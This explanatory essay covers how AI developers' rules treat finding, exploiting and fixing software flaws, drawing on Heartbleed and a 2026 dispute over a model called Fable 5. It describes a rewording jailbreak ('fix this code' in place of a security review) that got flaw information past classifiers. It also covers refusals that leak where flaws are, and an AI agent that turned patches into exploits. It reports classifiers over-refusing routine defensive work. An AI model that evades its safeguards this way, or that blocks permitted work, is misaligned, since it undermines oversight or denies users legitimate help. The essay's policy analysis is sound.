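# Why an AI model may help fix a software flaw but refuse to find it, or the reverse

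## What do finding, exploiting and fixing a flaw involve, and where can a model's rules separate them?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner does not want. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to do this. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. People have searched for vulnerabilities for decades, whether to fix them or to break in.

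AI models now do the same work on a large scale. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws for Project Glasswing. Through this project, the AI company Anthropic gives selected partners its strongest models for defensive work. Developers do not offer that ability to everyone, and their rules often treat a request to find a flaw differently from a request to fix one. This difference led to a public dispute in June 2026. According to the security specialist Kate Moussouris, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the Anthropic model Fable 5 refused when researchers asked it to review code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code".

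### The life of one flaw

Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat feature lets a computer check that the machine at the other end is still there. The computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the other machine sends the message back. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, the main study of the case, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains that OpenSSL never compared the number with the real length of the message. If the number was too large, the reply also contained up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay nearby in memory, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption keys.

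The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users the following March. Anyone could read it, but nobody reported a problem for two years. On 21 March 2014, Neel Mehta of Google found the missing check. At this stage, an attacker and a defender need the same things: access to the program and the skill or tools to notice the mistake. Specialists call such a flaw a zero-day until a patch exists.

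Whoever finds a flaw has to confirm it, usually with a proof of concept, a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real. A defender needs one to convince the software's maintainers, and later to check that the patch works. An attacker needs an exploit that also works reliably on other people's machines and obtains something worth having. With Heartbleed, getting from a proof of concept to a working attack took little extra work because the flaw was easy to exploit.

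Confirming a flaw does not always require an exploit. When Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for vulnerable servers, they sent a harmless request that vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered and patched versions ignored, so they read no private memory. A bug in their scanner caused it to wrongly mark between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts as safe. A request to a model for "a test that shows the flaw is there" may therefore require an exploit or something much milder, depending on the flaw.

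Once a flaw is found, a defender needs a private way to report it to someone who can repair the code, while an attacker needs everyone else to stay ignorant of it. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it later, usually by a deadline. Heartbleed's disclosure was less orderly. Google patched its own servers on the day of the discovery, and the network company CloudFlare learned of the flaw on 31 March, a day before Google told OpenSSL's developers. On 2 April a Finnish firm, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently, and its report reached OpenSSL through Finland's national cyber security centre on 7 April. OpenSSL published the flaw that day. A contributor to the mailing list run by Openwall (2014) guessed that OpenSSL did so because, if two groups could each reproduce the flaw, criminals probably could too, and waiting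 two more days would protect nobody. The guess fits the dates. Cisco, Juniper and the makers of Ubuntu learned of Heartbleed along with everyone else.

To fix a flaw, a defender has to understand its cause and change the code without breaking anything that depends on it, which an attacker doesn't need to do. For Heartbleed, writing the patch was the easy part. The OpenSSL advisory (2014) credits Adam Langley and Bodo Moeller with preparing the fix, which amounts to a check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its real one.

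Once the patch for Heartbleed was published, attackers who could never have found the flaw themselves could read where it was. The patch, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), is a 109-line file with a note that describes the missing check and what it exposes. The flaw was also listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2014-0160 (each entry is called a CVE). It had become an N-day, a flaw whose patch is public but not yet installed everywhere. In traffic recorded at four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before publication. Four sites cover little of the internet, so this is weak evidence that nobody knew of the flaw earlier. The evidence of attempts after publication is much stronger. They began within 24 hours and came from almost 700 sources.

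The last stage is installation, and it was by far the slowest. Defenders have to hear about the patch and apply it to every machine they run, and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Two days after publication the share was 11.5%, and on 4 June it was still 3.1%. When the researchers wrote to the operators of servers that were still exposed, those operators patched at a rate 47% higher than those not yet contacted. The patch also did not undo a theft that had already happened. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only about a tenth replaced their security certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

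Heartbleed took years to find, but the fix was only a few lines long. Other flaws are obvious once someone looks but very hard to fix, so a rule that seems sensible for one kind of flaw can suit the other poorly. Experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* (October 2026) regard repair as the real bottleneck now that models find flaws so quickly.

### Shared skill, uplift and two kinds of repair

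Developers openly acknowledge that security work is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that attack and defence "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) says the same of finding and fixing flaws in particular. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives the same example as the Heartbleed story, that identifying a vulnerability lets an attacker exploit it and a defender patch it.

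If the skill is the same, developers cannot sort requests by skill alone, and most turn to uplift instead. Uplift is what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do with the other tools available to them. It depends more on that comparison than on the model's output, as Anthropic illustrates with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that revealed Log4Shell in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could find it, would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but it would give none today because every scanner already detects the flaw. Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people a model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and comparing how far each group gets. There is less agreement on how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material"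 uplift into their policies and then have to judge for themselves what the word covers.

Those policies also tend to combine finding new flaws with exploiting them, as Amazon, Meta and OpenAI each do in the danger thresholds that the Forum collected in January 2026. That is a reasonable way to describe an attack, but it gives little guidance on a model that only finds a flaw, or one that finds a flaw in order to repair it.

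The second case comes up constantly, because "fix" covers two different requests. A known-flaw fix is a request to repair a flaw that someone has already identified, such as by adding a missing check. An open-ended fix is a request to repair whatever is wrong. The model has to find the flaws first, and a user who compares the code before and after can see where they were. "Fix this code" was an open-ended fix. Moussouris, in the passage that Willison quoted, describes a "find, fix, and test loop" that defenders run every day. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a programme for defenders, offers a longer version of the loop, from making an inventory of software to proving that the repair worked. A rule that permits one part of the loop and forbids another has to separate steps that defenders normally carry out together.

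### Where a developer can make the cut

Developers have four main places to enforce such a rule, and Anthropic lists all of them among Fable 5's safeguards.

- **Training.** The developer trains the model itself to decline some requests and to answer others.
- **Classifiers.** A separate, smaller AI system reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful.
- **Verified access.** The developer loosens the restrictions for users whose identity and work it has checked.
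- **Later monitoring.** Staff and automated systems look back over how people have used the model, and act on patterns that no single request would reveal.

Safeguards differ in how much information they can use. Training and classifiers work mainly from the conversation, and a request to find a flaw can be worded identically whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from a gang planning to extort the hospital. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that detecting malicious intent is very difficult without knowing who is asking and what the target is. Verified access provides some of that information, and monitoring adds a record of earlier activity.

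A classifier makes mistakes, so its developer has to choose which kind to risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. This margin causes over-refusal, which means blocking or declining legitimate requests.

Of the three tasks, exploiting a flaw is the least contested. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, although a test for a patch can look much like an exploit. Policies could plausibly differ on finding and fixing flaws. If each is either allowed or blocked, there are four possible rules.

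| Rule | What it means for a defender | What it means for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Allow both | The model can run the whole loop | The model can supply flaws as well as repairs |
| Allow only fixing | Someone or something else must find the flaws, unless open-ended fixes count as fixing | Open-ended fixes, if the rule permits them, can show where the flaws are |
| Allow only finding | People must write the patches themselves | The model supplies the part an attacker most needs |
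| Block both | The model helps with neither task | The attacker must use other tools or another model |

Allowing only finding seems perverse compared with the other options, because the model would reveal a flaw but not help repair it. This could be justified only if some repairs are themselves dangerous, for instance because they expose a flaw that nobody else had noticed or add faulty code to a working system.

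Real policies don't fit the table neatly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and only to trusted partners, so its policy is close to allowing both finding and fixing. Fable 5's is closer to allowing only fixing. Anthropic counts "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign. It aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would miss, but to allow many requests to find flaws that other tools could find anyway. A developer can apply one rule to verified users and another to the public, or one to easy flaws and another to hard ones. Developers still have to settle which of the table's four policies to choose for which people and flaws, and whether they can enforce that choice when a single request asks for both finding and fixing.

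## Why did one model refuse to review code for flaws but agree to fix it?

Much of the behaviour that Moussouris described follows from how Anthropic had categorised security work. From the outside, the refusal looks like a malfunction, since Fable 5 could hardly fix the code without first looking for its flaws.

### Anthropic's four categories

Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. Anthropic published the detailed list only after the dispute, when the model was back in service, and warned that the classifiers might change. The list is a good guide to what Anthropic intended in June, but it can't prove how the classifiers treated a particular request.

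The strictest category, prohibited use, covers work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. It includes ransomware, other malicious software, and the sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection software, but blocks them because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

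High-risk dual use is the everyday work of security professionals that looks just like an attack. It includes developing exploits, penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and hunting for flaws for a reward. Whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. Anthropic expects to block such work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy.

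Low-risk dual-use requests tend to be defensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or testing the protocols that encrypt web traffic. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of its safety margin. Benign uses include debugging, secure coding, installing patches and taking malware apart to see how it works. If a classifier blocks a benign request, Anthropic considers the block a probable false alarm.

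Requests to find or fix flaws are spread across the categories.

| Request to Fable 5 | Anthropic's category | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw that other widely available models would miss | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Find a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Fix a flaw that someone has already identified | Benign | Allow |
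| Fix a simple flaw that nobody has pointed out | Benign | Allow |
| Fix a difficult flaw that nobody has pointed out | None given | Unclear |
| Write an exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |

Anthropic divides up flaw-finding this way because Fable 5 gives an attacker little extra help when many other models can find the same flaw, but a great deal when only top experts would normally notice it. Anthropic also cites a long-standing view among security specialists, which the US government shares, that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers sometimes build exploits from published reports and patches, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation.

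It allows fixes because it counts the repair of simple or already identified flaws among the core defensive activities with "little-to-no chance for abuse". That is plausible when the person asking already knows about the flaw, but less so for an open-ended fix, where they may know nothing about the flaw until the model repairs it.

If a file contains a simple flaw that nobody has noticed, a request to find it is low-risk dual use, but a request to repair the same flaw is benign. A classifier with a wide safety margin may well block the first request. The list has no category for repairing a difficult unnoticed flaw, though Anthropic writes that it is beneficial for Fable 5 to "find and fix" a flaw that many other models could find. This implies that Fable 5 should leave alone a flaw that those models would miss, but nobody can tell which kind a file contains before examining it.

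In the first week, the classifiers were even stricter than this list suggests. SC Media reported complaints from security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that the model rejected anything remotely connected with security, even a request to read a blog post. Another specialist, Matt Suiche, reported that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, although secure coding is on the benign list. Anthropic had arranged for Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, to take over when a classifier blocked a request. As a result, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks in Anthropic's own evaluation.

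### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own teams, outside organisations and the US and British governments had already spent thousands of hours trying to jailbreak Fable 5, which means prompting it in a way that gets past its safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

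Researchers at Amazon reported one within days. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a partner in Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, but cited a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's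 Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday, 12 June, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Harvard Law Review classes the letter as an "is informed" requirement, an export control that the Commerce Department can impose by notifying a single company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

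Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended without agreement on Tuesday. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

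### What the Amazon researchers showed

The most detailed public account of Amazon's report comes from Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked for an opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for Luta Security, the company she founded, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers used open-source code with catalogued flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to "fix this code", Fable 5 complied. The researchers then worked further on the results by hand.

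Moussouris does not specify whether a classifier blocked the review or the model itself declined it. Either way, the pattern fits Anthropic's list, under which finding an easy flaw is blocked as a precaution but fixing it is allowed.

On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had identified a number of flaws and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned only the identification of a few minor, previously known flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought this ability to write a proof of concept was what had alarmed the White House, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He added that proofs of concept help security teams as well as attackers. Anthropic's list puts exploit development in a blocked category, so the demonstration was arguably a clearer breach of the company's rules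 than the discovery of a few easy flaws.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The results in the report therefore gave an attacker no uplift beyond what other models could already supply.

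This is good evidence about the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence about what the same request could obtain elsewhere. Catalogued and planted flaws are convenient for a test because the researchers know the right answers, but they may be much easier to find than the flaws Anthropic most wanted to keep from attackers. A better test would use the same request on code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find, and Anthropic's post reports no such trial. Stamos thought Fable 5 had limits. He told Axios that nobody could give it the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all the security bugs, and Amazon had not claimed to have done so.

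### How serious was it?

Anthropic and the government were partly comparing different things. Anthropic compared what the researchers had obtained with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so if a three-word request gets past one safeguard, an official might reasonably doubt the others.

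Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

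Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments are the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company changed them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if the government feared what a strong but imperfect safeguard might one day let through.

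The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Albergotti's source said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The report also said officials were alarmed by how many organisations Anthropic had added to the list for Mythos. The government's reaction therefore doesn't show how dangerous "fix this code" was.

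Amazon's researchers had documented the technique as a way to get past the safeguards and obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Publicly, the company's spokesperson said only that governments often consult large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon does not share the details. Amazon later joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

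Anthropic's main objection, in its statement of 12 June, was that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry. It also said that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so developers should aim to keep them narrow or difficult to produce, and monitor use closely. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

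Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been any bypass. She saw the researchers' prompts as ordinary steps in the defenders' loop of finding, fixing and testing. She thought Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to carry out these steps without making it worse at defence. She had seen a similar problem as a member of the US expert group that renegotiated earlier export controls, whose broad wording had accidentally covered defensive work.

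Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that it had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, including senior figures at Sophos, Adobe and Zoom. The signers argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is much stronger evidence of what specialists could already do with other models than of what Amazon had found.

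Whether this was a bypass depends largely on what the rule was for. If Anthropic meant to stop the public from using Fable 5 to find flaws, a request that revealed flaws defeated the rule. If it meant to withhold only the flaws that other models would miss, the researchers did not show that the rule had failed. Anthropic's explanation falls between these positions. It called the technique a bypass, but one that reached only into the safety margin and unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

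Anthropic blocked the technique anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier that stops the specific method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in some of the remaining cases, the model may give too little information to help an attacker. The figure covers only that method, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for the same thing. Anthropic admitted that the change would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement didn't estimate how many.

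Moussouris had predicted this problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that Opus 4.8 now replaced Fable 5 in the middle of ordinary defensive work. She argued that the organisations most in need of help would suffer most, because few would ever qualify for Mythos. She wanted to abolish only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or run up large computing costs. She gave no estimate of the extra blocks either, so it is hard to judge whether the new classifier was worth having. Its benefit is also doubtful if, as Anthropic's tests showed, weaker models could do everything it was trained to stop.

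### Why an open-ended fix contains a finding

The problem would remain even if everyone agreed that the Amazon report was harmless. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same request to find flaws, since the model has to find them before it can fix them. Even if the model doesn't describe the flaws, the changed lines show where they were.

Heartbleed's patch revealed the flaw in the same way. But OpenSSL published the patch, so defenders could install it while attackers studied it. Someone who asks a model to repair another person's program may be the only one who receives the repair, and has no obligation to share it.

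A rule that blocks finding flaws but allows open-ended fixing therefore doesn't reliably withhold information about them. Under such a rule, the model refuses a defender who plainly asks for a security review, but may give much of the same information to someone who asks for a repair. This can even favour an attacker, who has a motive to try different wordings, while an ordinary programmer may take the first refusal as final.

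The leak is only partial, however. A model asked to improve a file may make many changes unrelated to security, and the user must then work out which ones matter. Turning a repair into an exploit can also take considerable skill. Some repairs reveal hardly anything. For example, Anthropic's benign list includes translating code into more secure languages, which can remove whole classes of mistakes without anyone locating a particular one. The company also keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, which gives it some chance of noticing a user who repeatedly submits strangers' programs.

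A developer could close the gap by also blocking open-ended fixes. This would block much ordinary programming, because a person who asks why a program keeps crashing may be asking about a vulnerability without knowing it. Anthropic's new classifier moved in this direction and, as expected, raises more false alarms in coding and debugging. Allowing both tasks would also close the gap and spare defenders the refusals, but the developer would give up trying to withhold the most dangerous discoveries.

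The remaining option is to judge each flaw by how hard it is to find, regardless of how the user worded the request. This comes closest to Anthropic's stated policy, since it would allow finding and fixing easy flaws and block both for the hardest ones. It is also the most demanding option, because the safeguard cannot judge the flaw from the request alone and must also examine the model's answer, as Anthropic's classifiers already do. The classifiers would also need to estimate whether other available models could have found the same flaw, and the right estimate changes whenever another developer releases a better model.

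### When a refusal gives something away

Blocking an answer because of what the model has found also leaks information. If a model normally helps with a certain kind of code but stops at one particular file, the user may suspect that the file contains something worth hiding. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026 by CrowdStrike, a large security company, calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". Safeguards meant to keep models from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on. In July, Moussouris had written, half in jest, about a biology filter that the presence or absence of a denial is itself probably a leak of information.

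CrowdStrike presents the signal as an opportunity for defenders, but an attacker who sends the same code would see the same refusal. How much either learns depends on how selective the safeguard is. In its first week, Fable 5 blocked so much harmless work that a refusal revealed very little about the code. A classifier that blocked only requests involving a serious, unknown flaw would annoy far fewer people, but each refusal would reveal much more. Improving a classifier's accuracy can therefore make this leak worse, even as it makes the model more useful.

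A refusal is still a much cruder signal than a fix. It does not show which line is at fault or what an attacker could do with it, and it may be a false alarm. But even a rough idea of where to look first would help a defender with thousands of files to check.

### How the rule stood by late 2026

Anthropic soon stopped trying to keep the public from finding flaws in source code. According to the company, the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, would let users at every level of access look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did. Apart from this major exception, Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. It also widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at security work, so the classifiers would still block some harmless requests.

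Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, describes a similar rule for all its generally available models. Any user may ask for a secure code review, patches for known problems or help finding vulnerabilities in their own source code. The classifiers may still interrupt other security work, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works, but professionals who need to do such work can apply for verified access. The page extends the verification scheme to later models.

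Under this rule, a request to "review the code for security issues" is as acceptable as a request to "fix this code", if the user owns the code. The rule no longer depends on separating a repair from the discovery it requires. Anthropic now draws its main line for the public between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so the test for a patch is now a hard case, as the open-ended fix was in June. The ownership condition is also hard to enforce from a conversation alone, since anyone can copy open-source code and call it their own.

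## When could helping to fix a flaw be riskier than helping to find it?

In June 2026, Fable 5 was stricter about finding flaws than about fixing them. A developer could instead let a model find flaws but not fix them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that allows finding flaws but bans patching itself. They restrict certain steps in a repair, especially writing an exploit to test the patch. Other developers' rules may differ.

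Fixing a flaw carries some risks that reporting it privately does not. A public patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and testing the patch may require an exploit. Installing the patch changes a system people rely on. Sometimes the program a user wants to fix is itself an attack tool.

### What a patch tells an attacker

Anyone who read Heartbleed's patch could see which check the old version of OpenSSL lacked. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008) that a computer could do much of this analysis. They compared a program before and after a patch and searched for an input that would break a safety rule only in the unpatched version. They counted any such input as an exploit. Their method covered flaws in which a program accepts input that it should reject. Programmers usually fix these by adding the missing check, which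 reveals where the flaw is and what kind of input triggers it.

Brumley and colleagues produced exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and in one case in under 30 seconds. For some of the flaws, they knew of no earlier published exploit. An earlier study of Windows Update found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the observed internet addresses to check for a new patch. The first people to receive a patch could therefore have attacked many others before their copies arrived. The researchers concluded that defenders should consider anyone who has the patch to be "armed with an exploit".

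A blogger at the security firm Errata Security called the claim overstated in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008). The post argued that a working exploit takes many steps, that the researchers had automated only one, in certain cases, and that attackers had been studying patches by hand for some time. Both objections are fair. The researchers' definition of an exploit can include an input that only crashes a program, and they acknowledged that their method missed some repairs, such as one that enlarges a memory area instead of adding a check. They had shown that a patch gives an attacker a head start, but not that software could carry out the whole attack.

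By 2026, helping to fix a flaw could be riskier than helping to find it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes exploit_agent, an AI tool that the company's analysts found on an exposed server. The tool turned newly released patches for popular web applications into exploits and launched them. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that two months earlier, Google had not seen any fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

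The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The stolen data doesn't show how well the tool worked, because the operator could have stolen it using the password-guessing scripts and other ordinary break-in methods on the same server. Google concluded that attackers may find it more efficient to use models on N-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch leaves them far less to search.

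A second case in Google's report involved two flaws in PaperCut print servers. Security researchers, including a team at Huntress, used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on models hit hundreds of organisations. The case is good evidence of how quickly exploits can follow disclosure, but attackers had already exploited both flaws as zero-days in late August, so it does little to show that secrecy would have helped.

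The threat also has limits for now. Markovic reports that Google has complained about a flood of AI-written exploits that don't work, and autonomous attack tools still leave traces that make them easier to catch. But defenders can't rely on either limit. An attacker who tries to build exploits from many patches needs only a few of the exploits to work.

The danger comes from publishing a patch before everyone has installed it. It is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code, so it doesn't justify a model's refusal to write patches. If the model refuses, the maintainers will write the patch themselves, more slowly, and attackers will study that one instead.

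The argument is more convincing when applied to large numbers of patches. Each public patch for one of the many flaws Project Glasswing found gives attackers something to study before administrators have installed it. If models produce patches faster than administrators can install them, the number of N-days will grow. A developer might then reasonably want patches released at a pace users can handle, but a model can still help write them in the meantime. Brumley and colleagues similarly wanted software companies to rethink how they distribute patches, and suggested that companies could use the same technique to decide which flaws to fix first.

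An AI developer can also restrict turning a patch into an exploit, as Anthropic does when it blocks exploit generation. But a request to explain what a patch fixed is still hard to judge, because it could come from an administrator deciding how urgently to install the update or from an attacker.

### When the test for a patch is an exploit

The most direct way to check a repair is to attack the program before and after it. A model that helps with every part of a repair must therefore sometimes write an exploit. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how its models' answers to such requests depend on who is asking. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model with looser safeguards through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A smaller group, whose work includes authorised attacks on their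 own or their clients' systems, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber.

OpenAI's first example is a request for a proof of concept, with documentation, for CVE-2025-55182, a published flaw in the web software React Server Components. OpenAI says the purpose is to check a repair on a system that the user has permission to test. With the default safeguards, either the system flags the conversation or the model declines to write the exploit and offers something milder, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions, rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs, or a description of the flaw and its remedy. For a verified defender, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it against. It then offers to add a patched version for comparison, which is the part that would test a repair.

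In the second example, a user asks the model to test the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command there. The model declines even if the user is a verified defender, but offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees, writes the attack and tests it on a vulnerable copy. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable, so most of the difference comes from what the company permits.

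The first request contains no mention of a patch or of who owns the system. The same words get a refusal for one account and a working exploit for another, because OpenAI relies on what it has already checked about the user. The company still blocks even verified defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malicious software or exploiting other people's systems.

The milder help is much more useful to defenders who install patches than to those who write them, so the default safeguards are harder on the second group. An administrator who installs a supplier's patch often needs to know only that the new version is in place, and a version scanner can confirm that. A programmer who has just written a patch needs to know whether it works, which a version number can't show.

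Whoever finds a flaw often needs a proof of concept too, so that need doesn't make repair riskier than finding in general. OpenAI lists coordinated disclosure among the reasons a trusted partner might need one. The risk depends more on which program has the flaw. If a company finds a new flaw in software that only it uses, an exploit threatens mainly that company. An exploit for the React flaw could work on any vulnerable website whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Helping to test a repair for the React flaw can therefore be more dangerous than helping to find a flaw in the company's own software, unless somebody has already published a working exploit, in which case the model's version gives an attacker little extra help.

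OpenAI published these examples in May 2026 for GPT-5.5, and its later models may have different limits. The examples still show how a policy can permit repair but restrict a step that careful repair may require.

### Changing a system that people are using

Fixing a flaw can be riskier than reporting it because a patch changes the software and may break something else. A bad patch can take a hospital's appointment system offline, or leave the flaw in place while everyone believes it is fixed. A mistaken report usually does less damage, though large numbers of them take up a great deal of maintainers' time.

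Repair also requires permission from more people. Anyone can study open-source code and suggest a patch, but the maintainers decide whether to accept it, and the operator of each computer decides whether to install it. A stranger who changed someone's computer without asking would normally be breaking in, even if the change made it safer. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a project with the security firm Trail of Bits in which models and human experts look for flaws in open-source software and prepare patches. OpenAI says that maintainers still decide which patches to accept.

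These concerns matter a great deal for an AI agent that can change a live system, but much less for a model that only writes a patch in a conversation, because someone with authority still has to test and install it. The slower people are to install patches, the stronger the case for letting an agent do so. Borkmann and Fastabend (2026), two developers at Isovalent, a Cisco company, made this argument in *shirudo*, a proposal for a conference talk. They wrote that data centres and other large installations are typically slow to patch and restart their machines, while models as strong as Fable and Mythos have made security fixes more urgent. They thought an agent working closely with the operator was the natural choice to write a quick fix.

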